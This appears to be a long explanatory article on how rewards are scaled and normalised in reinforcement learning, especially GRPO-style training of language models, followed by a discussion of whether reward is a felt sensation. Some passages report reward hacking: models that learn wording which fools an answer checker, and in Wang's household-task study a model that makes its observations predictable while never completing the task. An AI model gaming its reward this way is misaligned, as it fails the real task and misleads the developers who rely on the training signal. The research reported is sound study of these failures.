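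Multiplying every reward by nine would also widen the gap, but it would achieve nothing for a table that starts at 0, because the errors would grow by the same factor. Sowerby and colleagues therefore keep all rewards between −1 and 1 when they search for the widest gap.

The other property is how far ahead the agent has to look. The subjective discount measures this: it is the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still the best one. If it is low, even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly. Among the random reward functions, those with low subjective discounts usually led to faster learning, but in a later test on the same grid, an intermediate value led to the fastest learning.

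The choice of rewards matters more when the goal is farther away. In a corridor of 60 squares, Q-learning was much slower with a single reward at the goal than with a penalty for every step. With only the goal reward, a table that starts at 0 gives the agent no guidance until it reaches the goal by accident. With step penalties, the initial zeros are optimistic, as they are after a negative shift, so the agent explores more systematically. Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons showed in 1993 that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of squares when only the goal is rewarded, but only polynomially when every step is penalized.

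Extra rewards for reaching subgoals can speed up or slow down learning. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal every three squares and gave each one a reward of −0.7 instead of the usual −1. The agent learned more slowly than it did without subgoals. When the subgoal rewards rose gradually towards the goal, it learned much faster.

Their program calculates these rewards from the intended policy and the rules of the environment. A designer who already has both doesn't need reinforcement learning, so the useful part in practice is the general advice to penalise steps and make rewards rise towards the goal. On the grid with lava, the program's rewards were −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 for the goal and −1 for the lava, compared with −0.04, 1 and −1 in a standard textbook. Over 100,000 steps, the agent preferred the intended action 88,364 times with the program's rewards and 83,666 times with the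 textbook's.

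## How are rewards scaled when language models are trained?

Language model developers use rewards from several sources on different scales, which gives them much the same problem as the engineers who trained one network on 57 Atari games. Most deal with it by normalising advantages within a small group of answers to the same prompt. This makes the reward's scale irrelevant when the only reward is for being right or wrong, but it can change what the model learns when rewards are graded or several are added together.

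### Two sources of reward

A reward model trained on people's choices between answers can output any number, such as −3.2 or 14. A program that checks answers usually gives one of two numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 0 for wrong and 1 for correct, and notes that many developers use only two values so that the language model has fewer ways to exploit the checker. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses −1 and +1.

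Checkers make mistakes. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker marked wrong were correct. The checker had often rejected them because the model wrote them in an unexpected form. Language models used as judges tend to make the opposite mistake. In another study, they accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

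If a checker's mistakes are random and happen at fixed rates, they only rescale and shift the average reward. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but the best policy stays the same. Mistakes that depend on an answer's wording do more damage, because the model can learn the wording that fools the checker.

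### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024, and it has become a standard algorithm for this kind of training. It needs no network to predict values. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the checker or reward model scores each of them, and the algorithm computes

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's spread

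The spread here is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every word fragment in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update then works much as in REINFORCE.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and one is correct. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average is 0.125 and the spread is 0.331. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875 / 0.331, or about 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. Other scales give the same advantages:

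| Rewards for wrong and correct | Average | Spread | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| −1 and +1 | −0.75 | 0.661 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 and 100 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

(Some programs calculate the spread with a slightly different formula, which gives 2.47 and −0.35.)

GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread, so shifting the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number has no effect. This was a problem for Cai and colleagues, who correct for a checker's mistakes by replacing its rewards with new ones that have the right average. For the checker above, the new rewards would be 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. GRPO would turn these into 2.65 and −0.38, the same values it gives for the uncorrected rewards, so they skip the normalisation and use the corrected rewards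 directly in the update.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

With a reward model, subtracting the average also removes the unknown constant that each prompt adds to its scores. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier here, because a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Suppose four answers score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0, 10, 20 and 30. Answers too similar for a reader to rank therefore produce as large an update as answers that range from useless to excellent.

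### When the choice between 0/1 and −1/+1 matters

Without normalisation or a baseline, the two conventions produce different updates. In the group of eight, rewards of 0 and 1 make the model more likely to repeat its one correct answer, and the seven wrong answers have no effect. With −1 and +1, all eight answers change the weights.

Using rewards of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 doubles the average update without changing its direction. The change doubles each reward and subtracts 1, and Williams's result on baselines means that subtracting a constant doesn't affect the average update. But that average covers every answer the model could give. In practice, the model writes a handful of answers per prompt, and developers often make several updates before collecting new ones.

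An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests how much a shift in rewards can matter. They trained two language models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem, and in separate runs updated the weights using only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. Without a baseline, this amounts to rewarding correct and wrong answers with 1 and 0 in the first case and 0 and −1 in the second, although they weren't comparing reward conventions. Those rewards differ only by a constant, so in theory the average updates are identical.

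Zhu and colleagues measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was correct. Learning only from correct answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a single attempt, but with more than eight attempts the model did worse than before training. Learning only from wrong answers improved the results for almost every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched GRPO. For the other model, Qwen3-4B, learning only from correct answers didn't help, while learning only from wrong ones raised single-attempt accuracy on a standard mathematics test to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO.

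Zhu and colleagues start their explanation from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Making a correct answer more likely makes all the others less likely, including correct ones the model didn't generate, so the range of answers narrows. Making a wrong answer less likely preserves the range, because most of the freed probability goes to answers that were already likely. They got their best overall results by using both kinds of answer and giving the correct ones less weight.

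### What dividing by the spread removes

With more than two possible rewards, dividing by the spread can change the direction of learning. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove this in *GradAlign* with a small counterexample, in which a policy chooses with equal probability among three actions with rewards 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 4/3, so the first two actions are below average and should become less likely. The exact update changes the three actions' scores in the proportions −4, −1 and 5.

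Now suppose the algorithm compares two actions at a time. These are the advantages for each pair, with the lower reward first:

| Rewards in the pair | After subtracting the average | After also dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 |
| 0 and 3 | −1.5 and 1.5 | −1 and 1 |
| 1 and 3 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

In the middle column, the advantages add up to −2 for the first action, −0.5 for the second and 2.5 for the third, which are in the correct proportions of −4, −1 and 5. In the last column, the totals are −2, 0 and 2, which are in the proportions −1, 0 and 1. The second action has the higher reward in one pair and the lower reward in the other, so its advantages cancel and its probability stops falling. In a group of two, dividing by the spread preserves only the order of the rewards, so replacing the reward of 3 with 300 would not change the last column.

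Normalising rewards in pairs can also reverse a choice between gambles. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 1 and a 15% chance of 10, the gamble has the higher average but gives the lower reward 85% of the time. The algorithm would therefore learn to take the certain reward, as it would with clipped rewards. Larger groups keep some information about the gaps between rewards, because a reward far above the rest still gets a larger advantage than one slightly above.

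Rewards with only two values don't have this problem, because there is only one gap between values and so no ratio between gaps for the division to distort. Yang and colleagues prove that for each question the average normalised update still points towards higher accuracy, and that the division affects only the update's size.

### Extra weight for very easy and very hard questions

The size of the update still matters when a model learns from thousands of questions at once, because it determines how much each question counts. The spread of a group of eight is 0.5 when half the answers are correct and 0.331 when only one is. Dividing by it doubles the advantages in the first case and triples them in the second:

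| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantages without the division | Advantages with the division | Total size without | Total size with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 and −0.125 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −1 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0.125 and −0.875 | 0.38 and −2.65 | 1.75 | 5.3 |

A group's influence is measured here by adding up its eight advantages, ignoring their signs. A group with one correct answer has 44% as much influence as an evenly split group if the advantages aren't divided by their standard deviation, and 66% if they are. The effect of this division grows with the size of the group. One correct answer in a hundred gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the division multiplies the advantages by about 10, compared with 2 for an even split.

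Whether this helps is disputed. The division gives extra weight to a rare success on a hard question, which seems worth a large update, but it gives just as much to a rare mistake on an easy question, where there is little left to learn. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn most efficiently from questions they get right about half the time, whose relative weight the division reduces. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, drops the division to avoid this bias.

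Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested several such choices in the same software, training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. On easy problems, the model soon got nearly everything right, so the spread of the rewards became very small. Dividing by this small spread made the updates too large and training unstable, so dropping the division improved accuracy. On hard problems, the spread stayed fairly large, and dropping the division made little difference. They measured the spread over the whole batch of prompts, so the test is only indirect evidence about dividing by each group's spread.

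The method that worked best in those experiments subtracted each group's own average and then divided by the spread of the whole batch. This seems a sensible compromise, since using a single divisor for the whole batch acts like a change in the learning rate. It protects against rewards that are too large or too small overall, but gives no extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, it would preserve the proportions of −4, −1 and 5.

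### How a tiny reward took over training

The division can also undo a designer's decision to make a reward small, as Wang found in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (July 2026). The task was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, where an attempt lasts up to 50 steps and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. Because successes were rare at first, Wang added a second reward. At each step, the model predicted a few features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. The second reward was 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step.

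This looks harmless. The changes cancel out over an attempt, as they do in a potential-based bonus, so the hints can add at most 0.1 to a return that is 10 for success. (The proof that such bonuses preserve the best policy doesn't apply, because the score depends on the model's own predictions.)

The trouble comes from groups in which every attempt fails. They all earn 0 for the task, so nearly all the differences in reward come from the hints, and dividing by the spread enlarges these differences to the same scale as those in other groups. Suppose the rewards for individual steps average 0 and have a spread of 0.02. A step that earns 0.08 then has an advantage of 4. If the designer cuts the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01, the same step earns 0.008, but the spread falls to 0.002 and the advantage is still 4. The coefficient cancels out as long as the hints account for most of the spread.

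Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. With each, the largest advantages in all-failure groups were between about 7 and 9, with no trend, and the success rate ended at 1% or less. The model had learned to make its surroundings predictable. Its predictions became perfect, and it used up all 50 steps without completing the task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why people don't just sit in a dark room if, as some theories hold, the brain tries to minimise surprise.

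With the 4-billion-weight model, the success rates late in training were:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward added | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward added, division dropped | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, division dropped | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward added, all-failure groups skipped | 39.6% |

Dropping the division was enough to prevent the collapse, but the model then did just as well without the prediction reward. Dropping the division after a collapse didn't help, because by then the model had no successes to learn from.

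In another test, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied by the same amount. The success rate fell to 23.4% but didn't get stuck at zero. This suggests that enlarged noise is harmful, but that the full collapse requires a reward the model can raise without doing the task.

Wang is an independent researcher working alone, and several of these figures come from one run each, so the difference between 49.5% and 52.6% means little. The collapse itself is much better established, because it happened in eleven runs covering three model sizes and groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts.

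### Several rewards in one sum

Many developers now reward a correct answer, the right format and a reasonable length at the same time, usually by adding the rewards and applying GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this discards information. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two answers per prompt. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the second answer earns only one reward, the totals are 0 and 1 but the advantages are the same, so an answer gets no larger advantage for earning both rewards than for earning one.

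The alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately, adds the results, and then normalises the sums over the whole batch. Before that last step, the answer that earns both rewards has an advantage of 2, and the one that earns a single reward has an advantage of 1.

Conflicting rewards can still cancel out under GDPO. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would provide one, but the second list is 1 minus the first, so the two normalise to exact opposites and, with equal weights, sum to zero under GDPO as well.

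In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO, though often by a small margin. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with GDPO had an accuracy of 32.8% and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

They also tried GRPO without the division, as in Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy was 29.3%, but the model never produced the right format. This is the strongest evidence here for keeping some kind of division. Without it, the format reward may be too small to have much effect. Rewards differ by at most 1 in a group whose answers differ only in format, but can differ by 6 in a group whose answers differ in correctness. The division puts the rewards in both groups on the same scale.

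On mathematics problems, the second reward was for answers of no more than 4,000 word fragments. These are the results on AIME, a difficult competition:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
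| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Neither method made the models more accurate on this test. They made the answers much shorter, and GDPO lost less accuracy in the process.

A developer might give the length reward less weight to protect accuracy, but reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than mathematics. With GRPO, the division probably contributes too. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies, so the division cancels its weight, just as it cancelled the coefficient in Wang's experiments.

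Giving the length reward only when an answer was also correct worked better than changing the weight. Under this rule, the 7B model's accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and 12.3% of its answers were over the length limit.

Because GDPO normalises each reward separately, a reward of 0 or 1 counts as much as a reward of 0 or 100. If the designer used the sizes of the rewards to set their relative importance, they have to restore it with weights after the normalisation. GDPO also enlarges small differences within each reward. A GDPO-style method prevented the collapse in Wang's household task, but the model ended up less successful than it was without the prediction reward.

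*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) instead changes only the divisor. When GRPO adds up several rewards, the spread of the total depends mainly on the reward that varies most. In the paper's example of four answers and three rewards, the third reward accounts for 91% of the variance, so differences in the other two barely affect the size of the advantages.

CorrGRPO divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. For three rewards, the divisor is √3, or about 1.7, if they are uncorrelated, and 3 if they are perfectly correlated, because all nine correlations are then 1. In the example, two of the rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and the other pairs have 0.11, so the divisor is 2.3, compared with 3.9 for GRPO.

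Correlations don't depend on units, so multiplying every reward by 10 leaves this divisor unchanged and makes the advantages ten times as large. Rewards of 0/1 and 0/100 are therefore no longer equivalent under CorrGRPO, but it should avoid the failure that Wang found, because when only one small reward varies within a group, the divisor is 1 and that reward stays small. With a single reward, CorrGRPO is the same as GRPO without the division.

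Hu and colleagues tested it on programming, with seven rewards for things like valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. The table shows the average share of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks:

| Size of model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
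| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO has the highest average at every model size, though not the highest score on every benchmark. GDPO's advantage over GRPO almost disappears in these results, except with the largest model. The main comparison doesn't include a version of GRPO that only drops the division by the spread, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the correlations and how much from dropping the division.

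### What right and wrong leave out

A developer can avoid most of these problems by using a single reward of 0 or 1. But such a reward can't rank correct answers, so a clear proof and a barely readable one both earn 1. An answer with one small slip also earns the same 0 as nonsense. Once a model gets every answer to a question right, it learns nothing more from that question under GRPO.

The reward also doesn't distinguish between policies that are always correct. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) notes that a model scores 1 whether it always gives the same correct answer or gives a hundred different ones. In principle, a small penalty for diverging from the reference policy favors, among these policies, the one that gives correct answers in the same relative proportions as the reference policy.

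Dymetman argues that real networks usually can't match that ideal, and that the best policy they can reach may be very different from it. In a toy example, three answers are correct, and the ideal policy gives them 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. One imperfect policy stays close to those proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of the time. If the penalty is small enough, the second policy scores higher, because its expected reward is 0.98, compared with 0.93 for the first. Training a model to eliminate its last few errors can therefore remove most of the variety in its answers.

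Graded rewards supply some of the missing information. For programming, Liu and colleagues used the share of tests a program passes as the reward, so passing nine out of ten earns 0.9. But the size of the gaps between rewards then matters again, and dividing by the spread distorts it. In a group of two, a program that passes every test gets the same advantage whether the other passes nine out of ten or none.

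### Squashing a reward that has no limit

Some graded rewards have no upper or lower limit. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions, in which the player asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. After each question, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the secret word. The reward was the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If a question raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the reward is log 10, or about 2.3. If the probability then falls back to 0.001, the reward is about −2.3.

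They compared several ways of taming this reward before applying GRPO to each turn:

- Leaving the reward alone worked poorly, because large negative values could outweigh the reward for winning.
- Measuring the change against an older copy of the model had the same problem.
- Squashing the reward with tanh, a curve that compresses every number to between −1 and 1, also worked poorly. It turns a tenfold rise in probability into 0.98 and a hundredfold rise into 0.9998, so a very good question earns hardly more than a good one.
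- Replacing negative rewards with 0 and leaving positive ones alone gave the best and most stable results.
- Removing the negative rewards and then rescaling the rest to a fixed range came a close second.

With negative rewards removed, the 4-billion-weight model found the secret word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for a model trained only on the final result.

The best-performing method has a theoretical weakness, because gains and losses don't cancel out as they do in a potential-based bonus. A model that goes from 0.001 to 0.01, back to 0.001 and up to 0.01 again receives 4.6, while a single rise would give it 2.3. Auzina and colleagues also penalised long games and repeated questions, which limits the incentive to lose ground and regain it, and the models asked fewer repeated questions after training.

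In this game, unlike in Wang's household task, the coefficient on the added reward mattered a lot. A value of 0.1 worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. Before this training, the model found only 37% of the words in eight tries, so many early groups must have contained only losing games, and the division presumably enlarged the small reward here too. The results probably differed because of what the reward measured. An agent can make its surroundings predictable by doing nothing useful, but it is hard to become surer of a secret word without asking good questions.

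## Is reward a sensation, such as pleasure or pain?

Nothing in the definition of a reward signal makes it a sensation, although the word "reward" came from the study of animals, where it does suggest a feeling. Developers who train language models shift, shrink and squash rewards whenever that makes training more stable, usually without supposing that they are changing how a model feels. The brain signal that best matches reinforcement learning seems to be neither a reward nor a pleasure. Whether a machine that learns from rewards could feel anything is a separate, open question.

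### Where the idea comes from

In the late 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how cats solve puzzles by trial and error. This work later became the basis for his law of effect, the rule that animals repeat actions that lead to pleasant outcomes and drop those that lead to unpleasant ones. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls this rule the foundation of reinforcement learning.

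Scientists later found ways to use the word "reward" without mentioning feelings. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, call reward an "operational concept" for the positive value an animal gives to an object, an act or a state of its body. They describe its function through behaviour, saying that animals approach and consume rewarding things and repeat actions that lead to them.

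Experiments also showed that a pleasant outcome isn't enough to cause learning. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If a sound is then played with the light before the food, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food. Psychologists call this blocking, and it suggests that animals learn from errors in their predictions. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on such findings in the 1980s when they developed temporal-difference learning.

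### What dopamine neurons respond to

In the 1990s the mathematics returned to biology. Schultz had recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1, there is no discount, and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on. The temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the next prediction minus the previous one, then matches the recordings:

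| Event | Reward | Temporal-difference error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst of firing |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | No change |
| Expected juice doesn't arrive | 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Firing drops below its usual rate |

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in this way. In the third row the monkey gets its juice, so the reward is 1, but the neurons don't react. They signal an error in the prediction of reward, which popular accounts confuse with reward itself when they call dopamine "the brain's reward signal".

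The third row is also a problem for the view that dopamine is pleasure. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) points out that the main pleasure of a treat comes from consuming it, even when we expected it.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, the leading theory was that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge recall that they believed this too, until Berridge's experiments on rats contradicted it.

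Rats can't tell us how much they like a food, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and colleagues used a toxin to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from two brain regions involved in motivation. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal, and they could still learn to dislike the taste. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue and eat more food without showing more signs of enjoying it.

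Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward, and that "liking", the pleasure reaction, depends on something else. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes several "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat's brain, where opioids and some other chemicals, but never dopamine, can double or triple the liking reactions.

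In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) found another hedonic hotspot. They injected three drugs, one of them an opioid, into a small region at the base of the brain, gave the rats weak sugar water and scored their facial reactions frame by frame on video. All three drugs increased liking reactions when injected into one part of the region, but none did in a neighbouring part, where the opioid slightly reduced them. The rats didn't lick their lips before the sugar water arrived, so the drugs seem to have amplified a response to the taste rather than simply setting off mouth movements.

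Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are too apathetic to seek them out. Some newer Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and at least 15% of patients who take them develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without enjoying these activities more. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* cautions that wanting and liking diverge mostly when drugs, disease or experimenters interfere with the dopamine system.

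Wanting can also change faster than simple reward learning allows. In another experiment, a lever signalled a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and rats learned to avoid the lever. When the researchers made the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives, the lever immediately became attractive. A Q-learning agent with a low value estimate for the lever would have needed new experience to raise that estimate.

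Even "liking" may not be a feeling. Berridge puts the word in quotation marks because these reactions can occur without awareness. In one study, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and were willing to pay more for it, than people who saw neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither kind of face changed how people rated their mood. Lip-licking in a rat is therefore good evidence that the rat is reacting positively, but weaker evidence that it feels pleasure.

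### The dopamine debate today

Dudhabhate and Costa describe the match between dopamine and prediction errors as probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Researchers have also tested the link by artificially stimulating rats' dopamine neurons when food arrives. The rats then learn about a cue they would otherwise ignore because another cue already predicts the food, an effect called blocking. But dopamine neurons are more varied than the original theory suggested, and some respond to events it can't easily explain, such as a switch between two equally good rewards. Dopamine also affects learning without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to revise the theory heavily or abandon it.

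*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is one of the strongest recent challenges to standard temporal-difference models. In the experiment, thirsty mice learned that a short tone came before sugar water, with either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice with the short gap needed 94 trials on average before they began to lick when they heard the tone, while mice with the long gap needed 8.8. Both groups therefore took about an hour and a half, so the extra trials didn't help the first group learn any sooner. The dopamine response to the tone developed after 36 trials with the short gap and 3.6 with the long one. Standard temporal-difference models don't predict this pattern, because they treat the learning rate as a free setting.

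Burke and colleagues explain it with a model in which each reward prompts the brain to look back for what came before it. Others argue that the brain learns by predicting future rewards. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a learned association more when no cue announces them, which seems to favour learning from prediction errors. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat different cues for the same reward as equivalent, which would protect the association when the extra rewards have their own cues. Both accounts concern how dopamine controls learning, and neither requires dopamine to be a pleasure.

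### The argument from shifting

Even if dopamine isn't pleasure, the reward itself might be. On the simplest version of this view, positive rewards feel good and negative ones feel bad. Tomasik gives an argument against it, partly based on lecture notes by the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert:

1. In a continuing task, adding the same number to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged.
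2. If there is a limit to how negative the rewards can be, a large enough addition makes them all positive.
3. If the sign of a reward determined whether an experience was good or bad, this addition would turn all the agent's suffering into pleasure.
4. But a robot that still calls for help whenever it is injured has not plausibly stopped suffering.

So the sign of the reward can't settle the matter by itself. The first two steps are mathematics, but there is a small gap between them and the fourth, because adding a constant to every reward can change how an agent explores while it learns, even if the best behaviour stays the same. Raising all the agent's starting estimates to match closes this gap. With a gamma of 0.9, adding 2 to every reward raises every value by 20, so each starting estimate is raised by 20 too. Suppose the agent earns −1 for moving from a situation it values at 3 to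 one it values at 5. The prediction error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 0.5. After the change it is 1 + 0.9 × 25 − 23, which is also 0.5. The agent makes the same updates and choices as before, even though every reward of −1 is now 1.

The fourth step is the most open to dispute, since someone could hold that two agents with the same behaviour have different experiences because their insides differ. But here the only difference is a constant that cancels out of every calculation. Tomasik adds that computers store a negative number as a string of zeros and ones, with no minus sign. It would be very strange if such a difference decided whether an agent was happy or miserable. Much the same reasoning applies to the size of rewards, since multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't obviously make an agent's pains 1,000 times worse.

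The argument doesn't cover tasks that the agent can end, because negative rewards then give it a reason to stop. Tomasik considers whether this marks the boundary between good and bad experiences. He finds this idea implausible, because people who knew exactly when they would die could still tell pleasure from pain, and a simple agent has no concept of death.

He prefers to call an experience negative if the agent tries to get out of it and avoid it in future. This definition works well for injuries, because an agent that found repair rewarding would hurt itself to enjoy the repair. It is less clear for a machine that balances a pole, which could be described as either seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. Animals may have a clearer boundary, because their brains seem to use partly separate systems for approach and avoidance, while a standard algorithm uses one number for both.

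### Happiness as better than expected

If the reward's sign is arbitrary, perhaps what matters is how the reward compares with what the agent expected. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) defines an agent's happiness as its temporal-difference error, so the agent is happy when the error is positive and unhappy when it is negative. The paper leaves aside whether the agent consciously feels any of this.

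The argument from shifting does not refute the definition. Once an agent's estimates have adjusted to a shift in its rewards, its errors are the same as before, and rescaling the rewards changes the size of the errors but not their sign. The definition also explains why news can matter more than a treat. In one of Daswani and Leike's examples, an airline passenger receives a free drink just before hearing that the engines have failed. The reward is positive, but the passenger's expectations drop by more than that, so the total is negative.

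Under this definition, an agent that knows its environment perfectly and predicts its own returns correctly has an average happiness of zero, however high or low its rewards are. The corridor robot's happiness is positive the first time it finds the exit and zero once it has learned the way. Daswani and Leike see some support for this in studies of lottery winners and accident victims, many of whom drift back towards their earlier level of happiness. They concede that the definition doesn't explain why some people have a higher baseline of happiness than others.

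Daswani and Leike's definition of happiness fits pain much less well, because a toothache that someone has had for a month and fully expects to have tomorrow still hurts. They could answer that they are defining happiness, not pleasure, and that they equate pleasure with the reward itself. But the argument from shifting then applies to their account of pleasure.

The definition also makes happiness depend on how an algorithm estimates future reward. Suppose two robots know the corridor and make the same occasional random moves. One uses Q-learning, which estimates values as if the robot always chose the best action, so a random step left from square 3 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17. The other uses SARSA, whose estimates account for the random moves, so its errors average zero. By this definition the first robot is less happy, although both take the same steps and earn the same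 rewards. That may be acceptable for a theory of happiness, since high expectations can make people unhappy too.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from 18,420 people who had played a gambling game on their phones and reported how happy they felt. The definition's average correlation with the reports was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the sum of the rewards. They call the result inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so rewards and prediction errors were nearly the same.

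Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, goes further and argues that valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience, is prediction error relative to a goal, just as heat is the motion of molecules. A learner has to register whether things went better or worse, and Berg thinks that doing this without feeling makes no more sense than molecular motion without heat. A learner does need a positive or negative number, but the argument seems to assume that this number must be felt, which is what it needs to show.

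Berg also accepts that an agent can fully expect a large penalty and still feel bad when it arrives, because the penalty thwarts its goal. But the temporal-difference error is then about zero, so the feeling must come from comparing the outcome with the goal rather than with the forecast. That comparison needs a neutral point between success and failure, which, by the argument from shifting, the rewards alone don't always provide. Berg answers the rat experiments by treating wanting and liking as two kinds of evaluation, each with its own feeling, though he leaves open whether liking involves a comparison with a goal.

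### Do simple learners matter morally?

Tomasik argues that even the simple reinforcement learners of 2014 deserved a very small amount of moral concern, and he doesn't take the argument from shifting to show that artificial agents feel nothing. He holds that sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many relevant mental operations a system performs and how complex they are. He also holds that artificial reinforcement learning captures some of these operations in a simplified form, and that these operations matter to an animal's welfare, unlike, say, the ability to add.

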